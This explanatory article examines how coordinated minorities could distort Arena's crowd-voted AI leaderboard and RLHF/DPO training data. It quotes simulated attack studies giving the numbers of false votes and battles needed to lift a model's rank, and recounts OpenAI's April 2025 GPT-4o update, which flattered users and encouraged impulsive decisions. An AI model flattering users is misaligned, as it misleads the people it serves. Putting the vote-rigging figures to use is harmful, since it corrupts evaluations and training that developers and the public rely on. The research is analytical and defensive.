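# Can a coordinated minority distort the human votes and ratings used to rank and train AI?

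## How human comparisons become rankings and training signals

Public leaderboards rank AI chatbots by which answers visitors prefer, and developers train chatbots on the same kind of judgement. Both use human preferences because most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. For example, two essays on the same question can both be correct even though one is better.

The basic unit is the pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Researchers call a collection of these comparisons, or of ratings, preference data. Preferences can't be verified like arithmetic, so a group that coordinates its votes or ratings might distort the result even when honest participants outnumber it. How much it can do so depends on how individual choices are turned into scores and on who can vote or rate.

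### From a vote to a score

The largest crowd-voted leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that voting began in April 2023 and drew around 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users over the next nine months. By 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

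Each vote comes from a battle, which Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes. A visitor types any prompt, two models with hidden names answer it, the visitor picks the better answer, and the site then reveals the names. A visitor who cannot decide may keep chatting with the same pair or, in the version that Chiang and colleagues describe, press "tie" or "both are bad". After the vote, Arena draws a new pair. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count, and visitors may cast as many as they like. Hiding the names guards against favouritism because voters who cannot tell which model wrote which answer can judge only the answers.

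Arena draws some models somewhat more often than others. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allows extra battles for new and leading models, and the scoring reweights the votes so that the uneven draw does not favour any model. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it.

To get from votes to scores, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor one number. If model A has the score a and model B the score b, then

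P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is one half when they are equal and gets closer to 1 the further a rises above b. The formula predicts votes from scores. To build a leaderboard, Arena works in reverse, looking for the set of scores that makes the votes it has collected most probable. If we ignore the weights, these scores make each model's predicted number of wins equal its real number of wins, with a tie counting as half a win and half a loss.

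Each model's score therefore depends partly on battles between other models. If B starts to do better against C, a win over B is worth more, and A's score changes even though A took no part in the battle. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) base their attack on this dependence. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) trace related weaknesses to a link with the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others it beats across all voters' rankings.

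Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which updates two players' ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. In December 2023 it explained that it had switched to a single fit over all recorded votes because most models stay the same after release, so the order of the votes should not matter. Under this method, a false vote does not lose influence with age, though later honest votes can dilute it, or the operator can find and delete it.

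The name Elo survives in the scale. Leaderboards stretch the Bradley–Terry scores so that 400 points mean ten-to-one odds of winning, which Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call a purely cosmetic step. (Their post gives the multiplier as 400. That is right for a formula written in powers of ten; with exp, as above, it is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 173.7.)

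If model A wins 520 of 1,000 battles against model B, or 52%, solving the formula for the difference in their scores gives a − b = ln(520/480), about 0.08. Multiplying by 173.7 converts this to a gap of about 14 points on the Elo scale.

### Why a rank can jump when a score barely moves

On 22 November 2026, 14 points also separated fifth place (1,507) from fifteenth (1,493) on Arena's text leaderboard, with nine models in between. In a direct comparison, voters would be expected to choose the fifth-ranked model over the fifteenth 52 times in 100, a difference too small for an ordinary user to notice.

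A model's rank depends only on how many models score higher, so a change in score affects it more when neighbouring scores are close. Places six to ten on the same leaderboard were within three points. A four-point gain would have moved the tenth model up to sixth, though it would have raised the model's chance of beating an equal opponent by only about 0.6 of a percentage point. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was seven points ahead and could have lost six without losing first place. The same amount of manipulation can therefore gain far more places where scores are close, which on a competitive leaderboard includes most of the desirable ranks.

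Each category leaderboard has fewer votes than the overall one, so a given number of coordinated votes makes up a larger share of its total. For creative writing, Arena (2026) had 1,508,322 votes on the same day, about a sixth of the overall total. That category also had a different leader. Claude Fable 5.2 was first by four points, and Gemini 4 Carbon was fourth.

As a corrective, Arena now reports a rank spread next to the raw rank, which is the range of places a model could hold given the statistical uncertainty in all the scores. The best place is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest, and the worst place is one plus the number whose highest plausible score is above this model's lowest. Models with overlapping spreads count as tied. A reader who uses the spread will make little of a jump from tenth to sixth. However, press releases tend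 to quote the raw rank, and the spread accounts only for sampling error. If a group has slanted the votes, more votes of the same kind narrow the interval around the wrong score.

LMArena has published the code behind its leaderboards and releases part of its voting data, so outsiders can rerun a leaderboard with votes added, changed or removed. Most estimates of what manipulation requires come from such reruns, including the figure of roughly a thousand votes in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025).

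### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers also use the same kind of choice to train models. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) outlines the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two answers to a prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build a predictor of what raters would prefer, then tunes the chatbot to give answers that the predictor scores highly.

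That predictor is the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Its training typically uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the numbers for the two answers in place of a and b. If a rater picks answer 1 when the reward model currently scores it 0.2 and answer 2 0.6, the formula gives the rater's choice a probability of 1/(1 + exp(0.4)), or 40 percent, and training adjusts the network to raise that figure. The push on the gap between the two scores is proportional to how far the probability falls short of 100 percent, here 60 percentage points. A label that contradicts the reward model's current prediction therefore produces a stronger push than one that confirms it, whether or not the rater was sincere.

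Developers then train the chatbot with reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving far from the starting model, because a chatbot trained on reward alone tends to produce odd text that happens to score well.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, leaves out the separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model:

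P(answer 1 preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(m₁ − m₂)))

Here m₁ is the logarithm of the ratio of answer 1's probability under the model in training to its probability under the starting model, and m₂ is the same quantity for answer 2. The parameter β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. The formula still has the Bradley–Terry form, but the scores now come from these probability ratios.

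Manipulated comparisons affect leaderboards and reward models differently. A leaderboard combines votes into a single score for each model. A reward model scores text, so a label on one answer also changes the scores of similar answers that no rater saw. A group could therefore slant a reward model on one topic while leaving most others alone.

A single false vote can distort both a ranking and a developer's training data, because the same feedback can be used for both. Arena's *How It Works* says that votes shape the leaderboards and that some of users' feedback goes to model developers. Arena's policy also allows it to share conversation data with companies that test unreleased models on the site. LMArena has told its users that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained". The company has an interest in saying so, but the data sharing makes the claim plausible.

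### Who may enter

Preference data comes from three kinds of source, and they differ most in who can get in.

Any visitor can vote on an open platform such as Arena, and anyone who uses a chat product can click its feedback buttons. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that, as of May 2023, ChatGPT users could rate a single answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down and add comments. Users who asked for a second attempt could also make a pairwise comparison by saying whether the new answer was better, worse or the same. Feedback from the buttons does reach training. OpenAI trained reward models for GPT-4 on user reports of non-factual answers, combined with additional labelled comparisons. But the company decides which clicks to use, and users can't tell whether a particular click had any effect. Rater pools, by contrast, are closed. The developer recruits the raters, usually pays them, gives them instructions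 and can dismiss them.

The sizes of three datasets that Chiang and colleagues compare complicate the case for ranking the rater pool as the safest of these.

| Dataset | Who supplied it | Conversations | People | Conversations per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Recruited raters | 338,704 | 143 | about 2,370 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 66,497 | 13,500 | about 5 |
| Arena, January 2024 | Any visitor | 243,329 | 90,051 | about 3 |

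Ten average members of the Anthropic pool supplied about 7 percent of its data, while ten average Arena visitors supplied about 0.01 percent of Arena's. A closed pool is harder to enter, but each member supplies a share of the data hundreds of times larger. An outsider would need many accounts or a great many votes to match that share on an open site. The Anthropic figures date from 2022 and current pools may be much larger, so the table illustrates the trade-off but does not measure today's risk.

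### Coordinated, careless and unusual

A coordinated minority is a group, or one actor with many accounts, that submits votes or labels according to a shared plan and is outnumbered by honest participants. Employees who agree to vote for their company's model whatever it writes are one example. Korean speakers who independently favour the model with the best Korean don't count, however lopsided their votes, because they have no shared plan.

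*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) similarly distinguishes adversarial voters, who promote a target model, from apathetic voters, who click at random, and arbitrary voters, who do their best on questions whose answers depend on taste.

A careless vote does less harm than a coordinated one because it favors neither model. In the example above, honest voters prefer A 52 percent of the time. If a tenth of the votes are coin flips, A's share falls to 51.8 percent and A still leads. If the same tenth all go to B, A's share falls to 46.8 percent and B leads. Just under 4 percent would have been enough to produce a tie. Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast when they altered a set of 55,000 real Arena votes. When they replaced 10 percent of the votes with random ones, one of three test models rose five places, another fell five and the third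 did not move. When they had 10 percent cast for the model under test, each of the three rose at least four places. The random votes caused such large shifts partly because the three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the data.

Unusual taste is harder to distinguish from manipulation. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science undergraduates clear guidelines and unlimited time to judge qualities such as reasoning and writing style in answers to open-ended questions. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Four students are a small sample, but if conscientious raters disagree this much, an operator who deletes votes for departing from the majority will delete sincere votes along with manipulative ones, and a manipulator can avoid detection by targeting the prompts on which raters disagree.

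### What counts as distortion

Distortion here means a departure from the result that the other participants would have produced without the group, since nobody can observe the models' true quality. It can take three forms. A leaderboard is distorted if removing the group's votes changes the order. A reward model is distorted if it scores answers differently than it would have without the group, for instance by preferring a kind of answer that honest raters would have marked down. A deployed model is distorted if the group's influence changes the answers that the chatbot gives the public.

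Evidence of distortion at one stage does not establish distortion at the next. A slanted reward model may have little effect on the finished chatbot. Training penalizes moving away from the starting model, which limits how far it can follow the reward, and developers add other data and test the result before release. DPO has no separate reward model to check for a slant, so the deployed model is the first place a slant can show up.

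## Who gains from a distorted result, and what has been observed

The order of the models near the top of Arena's leaderboard matters to the companies that make them, to Arena, and to people who bet on the ranking, even though a user could hardly tell those models apart.

### What a high rank is worth

Developers want a high rank because customers and the press treat it as an independent assessment. The Next Web (2026) reported in January that developers and labs consult the rankings before releases and product decisions. It also described business buyers who now ask which AI to trust rather than how to get it, and who consider vendors' claims and standard benchmarks unreliable. First place on a leaderboard that the vendor doesn't control is persuasive to such buyers.

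The dollar value of that gain is hard to estimate because sales also depend on price, features and brand. Developers have reasons not to use false votes, too. A company that got caught would damage its reputation beyond the leaderboard, and it can improve its rank in other ways, such as testing many variants privately and releasing the best one.

Arena itself has become a large business. According to The Next Web (2026), it began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and incorporated in April 2025. By June 2026, The Next Web was calling its leaderboard the "de facto scorecard" for frontier models. In September 2025, Arena started selling performance analyses, built on its users' feedback, to AI labs and other companies. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena's annualised revenue rose from $30 million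 in January 2026 to $100 million in June, and in October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

Arena sells measurements of AI models, so it has a strong reason to stop manipulation. It has much less reason to announce any manipulation it finds, and its paying customers include companies whose models it ranks. Arena's silence is therefore limited evidence that no manipulation has occurred, though none of this suggests that Arena alters scores.

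### Betting on the leaderboard

Some people can profit from a changed rank without any link to an AI company. On the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20 percent. Both run monthly markets on the best AI model, and both settle them on Arena's text leaderboard. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) sets out the rules for December 2026:

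| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract names | a model | a company |
| Time of check, 31 December | 10 a.m. Eastern | noon Eastern |
| Winner | best "Rank (UB)" | best "Rank" |
| Tie-breaks, in order | higher score, more votes, earlier release | higher unrounded score, alphabetical order of companies |

Both use the version of the table without style control, Arena's adjustment for features such as the length and formatting of answers.

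Kalshi's "Rank (UB)" is the best place in a model's rank spread, so several models can share first place, and Kalshi then picks the winner by raw score. A contract can therefore pay out in full on a lead that counts as a tie in Arena's own statistics. Polymarket's rules for a June 2026 contract, *Best AI model on June 20*, break ties by the unrounded scores behind the table and, if those match, by the alphabetical order of the model names. An older rule, for October 2025, used the highest score and then alphabetical order. Polymarket gave the example of a tie between Google and xAI, which Google would win, so a bet on Google needed only a tie to pay out.

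The check happens once, so a distortion has to last only until noon. The June rules cover an outage of Arena's site at that moment, but not votes that Arena later removes. Castle, a company that sells protection against bots, describes a similar case from June 2026, in which Kalshi paid out on a Spotify chart before Spotify removed over 500,000 artificial streams. Nobody has shown that the bettors were behind those streams.

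Other contracts are even more exposed. Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31* pays if any model reaches a set score at any time before the end of 2026, so a brief spike would be enough. It had drawn $89,000 in trades. Polymarket has also offered contracts on the score at which Anthropic's next Claude Mythos model would enter the leaderboard. The thresholds were ten points apart, and about $500,000 had been traded across four of them. A new entry may have little more than the 1,000 votes that Arena requires for a listing, in which case each false vote would affect its score far more than it would an established model's.

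The monthly markets are the largest. DeFi Rate's volumes for August 2025 through October 2026 total about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. Polymarket's busiest month was December 2025, with $36.3 million. Trading stayed above $11 million a month through June 2026, then fell to $4.2 million by October.

These figures overstate what a manipulator could win. The same share adds to the volume each time someone resells it, and Kalshi's total counts every contract at its $1 face value even if it sold for pennies. Some of the volume may also come from wash trading, in which people trade with themselves through related accounts. Columbia University researchers estimated that this inflates Polymarket's volume, but stressed that their method gives only estimates (Fortune, 2025).

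A bettor who spends $10,000 on shares at 20 cents gets 50,000 of them. If false votes raise the chance of winning from 20 to 70 percent (Castle's example), the expected payout rises from $10,000 to $35,000. The bettor could then justify spending up to $25,000 on the votes, less an allowance for the risk of failure.

A large purchase pushes up the price, so whether anyone could build such a position depends on how heavily the contract is traded. The June 20 contract had only 105 traders and about $8,000 in volume, too little to pay for much of a campaign. A March 2025 contract on whether Google would have the top model had 2,210 traders and $936,000 in volume, according to Polymarket.

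The difficulty of rigging a bet also depends on the leaderboard's current standings. On 24 November 2026, Google's models held the top three places without style control, with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523. Traders on Polymarket gave Google a 97.25 percent chance of winning the November market and Anthropic 1.45 percent. A successful bet on Anthropic would have collected about 69 times the stake, but voting Google out of first place would have meant pushing down three models. On Kalshi, where each contract names one model, a bettor on Google's second-placed model would only have needed to close the 11-point gap to the first.

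### What has come to light on Arena

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone rigging Arena's votes. Arena's clearest statement is in a January 2025 note it contributed to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, where it said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. The researchers had told Arena about the weakness in August 2024, so it had had several months to look for manipulation.

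That statement is almost two years old and was made before most of the money was involved. Arena was not yet a company, and all of the $202 million in trades on Polymarket came later. Arena does not appear to have repeated or withdrawn the statement since, or to have announced that it removed votes because of manipulation.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists well over a hundred changes between late April and late October 2026, and none mentions manipulated votes. The one entry that might raise suspicion is from 12 July, when Arena limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes cast since 1 July and gave no reason. This could have an innocent explanation, such as a change to the model, and the four did not include the text leaderboard, which is used to settle the betting contracts.

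The log does record biases that no attacker caused. In May, Arena began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just used. Arena added a correction for each bias to its scoring formula. Such biases are fairly easy to find because they affect thousands of votes in the same way. A group that votes for one model on varied prompts would not leave such a regular pattern.

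One anonymous forum user claimed to have manipulated Arena's rankings to win bets on two markets, and readers estimated the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. LMArena responded that people may not notice when it filters out their votes, and the forum reportedly removed the post at LMArena's request. In its response, LMArena apparently did not say whether it had caught this user, so the claim has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

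The lack of confirmed cases is more reassuring if the public would be likely to hear of one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we start with a 20 percent chance that someone has rigged the leaderboard. If a rigging campaign had a 90 percent chance of coming to light, hearing nothing should lower our estimate to about 2 percent. If it had only a 25 percent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 16 percent. Arena's situation looks closer to the second case.

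When scores are close, even a small campaign can distort the ranking. Honest voters disagree so often that a few hundred unusual votes do not stand out, and outsiders lack the records to search for them properly. The voting data that Arena shares are anonymised and cover prompts, outcomes and pairings of models. To find one actor behind many accounts, an investigator would want to know which votes came from the same account, device or network. Arena can look for such links, but it has commercial reasons not to disclose what it finds. It also has a good security reason, because manipulators could learn from published cases what to avoid.

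Betting market results offer a little evidence against frequent rigging. In DeFi Rate's record, Google won every month on Polymarket from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won in October. If bettors regularly rigged votes to make an underdog win, the winner might change more often. But false votes that kept the leader in first place, or that targeted lower places, would leave the same record.

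Simulated attacks are weak evidence that rigging occurs. Min and colleagues added false votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones and found that hundreds were enough to improve a model's rank. The test shows that this many votes can manipulate the scoring formula, but not that anyone thought the attempt worthwhile or that their accounts would have got past Arena's filters. *Exploring and Mitigating* likewise limits its own result to a leaderboard without bot protection and similar defences.

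### A model that changed without an attacker

The best-documented case in training involved no manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update to GPT‑4o made the model sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight, and for this update it added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too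 much focus on short-term feedback.

Both explanations come from OpenAI, which called its assessment early. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separates the effect of the clicks from the effects of those changes. The case therefore suggests that user feedback helped shift a deployed model, but it does not show by how much.

OpenAI's checks missed the sycophancy. The update did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users, and the results showed that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results and released it. The trial repeated the error in the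 training signal, because both relied on what users liked in the moment.

The pressure on GPT-4o came from ordinary users who shared a preference without coordinating, so a new sample of users shared it too. If a coordinated minority had slanted the training signal towards answers that most people dislike, a trial on other users might well have exposed the slant. The minority would have a better chance of avoiding detection with a slant that most users enjoy, or with one on a topic that few users ever raise.

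OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The fault was noticed quickly because it affected conversations of every kind, and OpenAI could undo the update because it still had the old model.

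## How many coordinated votes it takes to move a leaderboard

A group needs fewer votes to move a model up Arena's leaderboard than the leaderboard's size suggests, because a model's score depends mainly on its own battles. By November 2026, the text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes spread over 427 models. Each vote involves two models, so the average model had been in only about 43,000 battles.

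### What a false vote is worth

The Bradley–Terry model lets us estimate the effect of false votes by hand. Suppose a model has w wins and l losses, and treat all its opponents as a single opponent of average strength. The odds of winning are then w to l, which puts the model 400·log₁₀(w/l) points above that opponent on the Elo scale. If a group adds k wins, the score becomes 400·log₁₀((w + k)/l). When we subtract the old score from the new one, the losses cancel:

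gain = 400·log₁₀(1 + k/w)

The gain depends only on the ratio of false wins to existing wins.

A model with 20,000 battles and a 55 percent win rate has 11,000 wins and 9,000 losses, which puts it 34.9 points above the average opponent. Adding 700 false wins raises its win rate to 56.5 percent and its lead to 45.6 points, a gain of about 10.7. Each false win adds about 0.016 points, so gaining one point takes roughly 63 votes.

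Voting against a rival can be more effective than voting for the target, because models near the top have fewer losses than wins, and adding k losses to a model lowers its score by 400·log₁₀(1 + k/l). For the model in the example, 700 false losses would lower its score by 13.0 points. In a battle between the target and its rival, one vote raises the target's score and lowers the rival's.

The formula holds the opponents' scores fixed and ignores the differences between them. Holding the scores fixed introduces little error, since 700 false losses spread over a hundred opponents barely move any of them. Ignoring the differences matters more because, in the full fit, as in training a reward model, a vote's pull on a score depends on the gap between the result and the prediction. A win over an equal opponent has a pull of 0.5, compared with 0.09 for a win over a model that the target should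 beat ten times out of eleven and 0.91 for a win over a model that should beat the target that often. Arena's vote weighting and style adjustment also change the result. The formula therefore gives only a rough estimate of the number of votes needed.

### Few votes, many battles

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, researchers from Google and four universities estimated how many votes it takes to move a model to a chosen rank on Arena. They started with 1,670,250 real Arena votes by 477,322 users and simulated an attacker who opens battles between randomly drawn models. The attacker votes for the target model whenever it seems to be one of the two and otherwise doesn't vote. The researchers recalculated the scores after every 1,000 battles and stopped when the target reached the chosen rank.

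| Starting place | Real votes | Place reached | False votes | Battles opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 20,071 | 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd | 77,509 | 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 4th | 19,307 | 1st | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| 5th | 47,703 | 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 5th | 47,703 | 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 129th | 2,443 | 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The second-placed model had 20,071 votes and needed 696 more to reach first place, almost the same number as in the worked example. The match is partly luck, because the real count depends on the model's win rate and the gap it had to close, but it confirms that the formula gives the right order of magnitude.

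An attacker has to open many more battles than it votes in, because the target model rarely appears. With 129 models drawn equally often, each appears in about 1.6 percent of battles. To cast 3,127 votes for the fifth-placed model, the attacker had to open 206,000 battles and leave nearly all of them without a vote. Users in the record cast 3.5 votes each on average, so it would take about 59,000 of them to vote in that many battles. A platform is more likely to notice this traffic than 3,127 false votes among 1.67 million.

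Reaching a given number of votes for a new model can take far fewer battles than an even draw among models implies. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran 100 battles on the live site. Two models from the Yi-Lightning family, released two days later, wrote 20 percent of the answers in equal shares, so each appeared in up to a fifth of the battles. At that rate, 700 votes for one model would take about 3,500 battles instead of 45,000. A hundred battles on one day is a small sample, but the result fits Arena's stated policy of giving new models extra battles.

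A new model also has few real wins. At the 1,000 votes Arena requires for a listing, a model with a 55 percent win rate has 550 wins, and 35 false ones would raise its score by the same 10.7 points. That gain would be hard to distinguish from chance, since the standard error at 1,000 votes is about 11 points. At 20,000 votes the standard error is only about 2.5 points, so the same gain would lie well outside the range that Arena's rank spread allows for.

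These attacks depend on voters knowing which model wrote which answer. Cho and Kim (2026) found in *InterPol* that hidden names can often be inferred from the text. The inference does not have to be perfect. In *Exploring and Mitigating*, lifting the last-placed model by fifty places took 1,246 votes across 80,000 battles when the attacker always recognised the model, and 1,383 votes across 100,000 battles when the attacker was right 90 percent of the time.

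The main results assume that the attacker recognises the target model with 95 percent accuracy, with errors both in missing it and in mistaking other models for it. Across 45,000 battles, an attacker who wrongly recognised the target in 5 percent of those without it would cast about 2,200 stray votes. The published counts are too low to include these votes, so they appear to cover only battles in which the target took part. Stray votes fall on many models and should largely cancel out, but they would add to the activity that a platform could detect.

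### Votes in other models' battles

The attacker in that simulation leaves about 98 percent of battles unused. Min and colleagues used those battles too, since each model's score depends partly on other models' results. For example, a false vote against the model just above the target may let the target pass it.

In one simulation, an attacker had 20,000 new votes to add to a record of about 1.7 million. The six target models started at 92nd place on average. When the attacker voted only in the target's battles, the targets gained about four places, and when the attacker voted in every battle, they gained about ten. With 5,000 votes, the gains were at most one place and five places respectively. Even when the target never appeared in the simulated battles, votes between other models raised it by five or six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes to the final count reduced the attacker's gain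 by about one place.

The headline figure of hundreds of votes is plausible for moving a model one place where scores are close, but the ten-place gain took 20,000. Results near the top were also much weaker. Across 22 further models, many of them highly ranked, voting in every battle raised the target about two places on average, compared with about one place for voting only in the target's battles. A model in fourth place did not move under any strategy. The method therefore works best in the middle of the table, where a few points can move a model several places and its rivals have fewer votes.

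Voting against a target model's rivals, as well as for the target, reduces the number of battles an attacker has to open. Cho and Kim simulated attacks on about 140,000 battles that Arena released in July 2025. Moving a model from fifth place to first took 1,618 votes and 45,800 battles when the attacker voted only for the target. When the attacker also voted against the three models that started at the top, it took 3,066 votes but only 22,200 battles. For second place, the number of battles fell from 16,800 to 2,000. An attacker can choose between casting more false votes and opening more battles, so a defence that monitors only one of these will miss part of the activity.

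### How the budget grows with the leaderboard

Fleisig and colleagues worked with a smaller set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. A fairly large group of models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 false votes, or under 2 percent of the total. With up to 10,000 false votes, their more thorough strategy raised 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places and every model below second place by at least one.

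Two percent seems hard to square with the 696 votes in *Exploring and Mitigating*, which were 0.04 percent of the record. The two studies count different things. The attacker simulated by Fleisig and colleagues votes in every battle, while the figure of 696 leaves out some 44,000 battles that the attacker opened and abandoned. If we count battles opened, the results are much closer:

| Study | Move | Battles opened, as a share of real votes |
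|---|---|---|
| Fleisig and colleagues | up 2–3 places | under 2% |
| *Exploring and Mitigating* | 2nd to 1st | 2.7% |
| *Exploring and Mitigating* | 129th to 125th | 1.4% |
| Min and colleagues | up about 10 places, from around 92nd | 1.2% |

Small moves tend to require battles equal to one to three percent of the leaderboard's total. Longer climbs near the top require more, and moving from fifth to first took 12 percent.

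Fleisig and colleagues tested datasets from a quarter to twice the original size, with false votes kept at about 10 percent. For their voting attacks, the gain in rank stayed about the same, so the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the dataset. This matches the formula, since a model with twice as many wins needs twice as many false ones for the same gain. The test is less informative at the larger sizes, because the researchers made those datasets by resampling existing votes. Resampling also doesn't add new models, which a real leaderboard gains as it grows.

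Arena's total votes rose about 5.5-fold between the record of 1.67 million and November 2026, while the number of models rose from 129 to 427. The average model therefore went from about 26,000 battles to 43,000. A group that votes only for its target would now need about 1.7 times as many votes for the same gain in points. If Arena drew models evenly, the group would have to open about 5.5 times as many battles to cast those votes, because its target would appear in a smaller share of them. So far, growth has made manipulation more work mainly by adding models, and Arena gives up some of that protection when it draws new and leading models more often.

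If the 2 percent figure carried over to the text leaderboard, raising a model two or three places would take about 185,000 votes. Arena's code and search leaderboards have around 100,000 votes each, according to Fleisig and colleagues, so the same rise there would take about 2,000.

The test by Zhao and colleagues used a much larger share of slanted votes, 10 percent. At 1 percent, two of their three models rose two or three places but the third fell two, so an effect of that size is hard to distinguish from noise in a dataset of 55,000 votes.

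They also changed existing votes instead of adding new ones, which gives each false vote more effect than an outsider's vote would have. In the worked example, turning 700 losses into wins would raise the score by 24.8 points, more than twice the gain from adding 700 wins. Ten percent of the votes on the current text leaderboard would be about 920,000, so the result is more relevant to small or new leaderboards than to Arena's main one.

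### Which places move most easily

The formula can also be turned round to give the number of false wins needed to close a gap of d points:

k = w·(10^(d/400) − 1)

The cost is low when the gap is small or when the model has few wins.

Suppose every model on Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 had 11,000 wins, as in the worked example. The second-placed model would need about 450 votes to close the seven-point gap to the leader and gain one place. The tenth-placed model would need about 260 votes, or 64 per place, to make up the four points to sixth. The fifteenth would need about 920 votes to reach fifth.

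The simulations show the same pattern. In *Exploring and Mitigating*, the fifth-placed model needed 322 votes to reach fourth but 2,367 to reach third, because the gap to third was much wider. Fleisig and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of how easily strategic voting could move a model was the number of models within 50 points above it. All the features they tested together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation, though that figure may be too high because the sample had only 55 models.

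Low-ranked models usually have few wins because they have fought fewer battles and lost most of them. The last-placed model in the simulation had 2,443 votes. If it had won a quarter of its battles (an invented figure), it would have had about 610 wins, and one false win would have added 0.28 points, eighteen times as much as in the worked example. On average, low-ranked models needed 30 percent of the votes that high-ranked ones did to climb a few places. Lifting the last-placed model to 79th took 1,304 votes, less than half the number needed to move the fifth-placed model to first. A rise to 79th would be of little use to a leading developer or a bettor, so the moves that take the fewest votes are often the least valuable.

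Category leaderboards are a more attractive target, because a small number of votes can decide first place, which a company might advertise. Creative writing receives about a sixth of all votes. If the model in the worked example had the same share of its battles in that category, and the same win rate there, 114 false wins would raise its category score by 10.7 points. Visitors write their own prompts, so a group can direct nearly all its votes to one category.

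When two models are almost tied, a few votes can decide which ranks higher. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a fast approximation to find the votes with the most influence on a ranking, then removed those votes and refitted the scores to check the result. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

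| Dataset, with human judges | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The models' scores implied that it had a high chance of winning both battles, so each loss lowered its score a lot. Deleting the two votes put it in first place.

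A realistic attack would need more than two votes, because Huang and colleagues chose which two to remove after seeing the complete record, while an outsider can only add new ones. It would not need many more, though. If each removed vote was an upset with a pull of about 0.9, adding four wins over equal opponents would have had a slightly larger effect. The top two models were so close that a few honest voters could have changed their order by chance.

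MT-bench's ranking was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses 80 prepared questions and expert judges. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and they found that rankings are more robust when the gaps between scores are larger. Wide gaps might therefore explain the result even if the judging was no better. Reporting uncertainty does not remove the problem. On some leaderboards ranked using confidence intervals, a sole leader lost that status after they removed a small share of the votes.

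### What the simulations leave out

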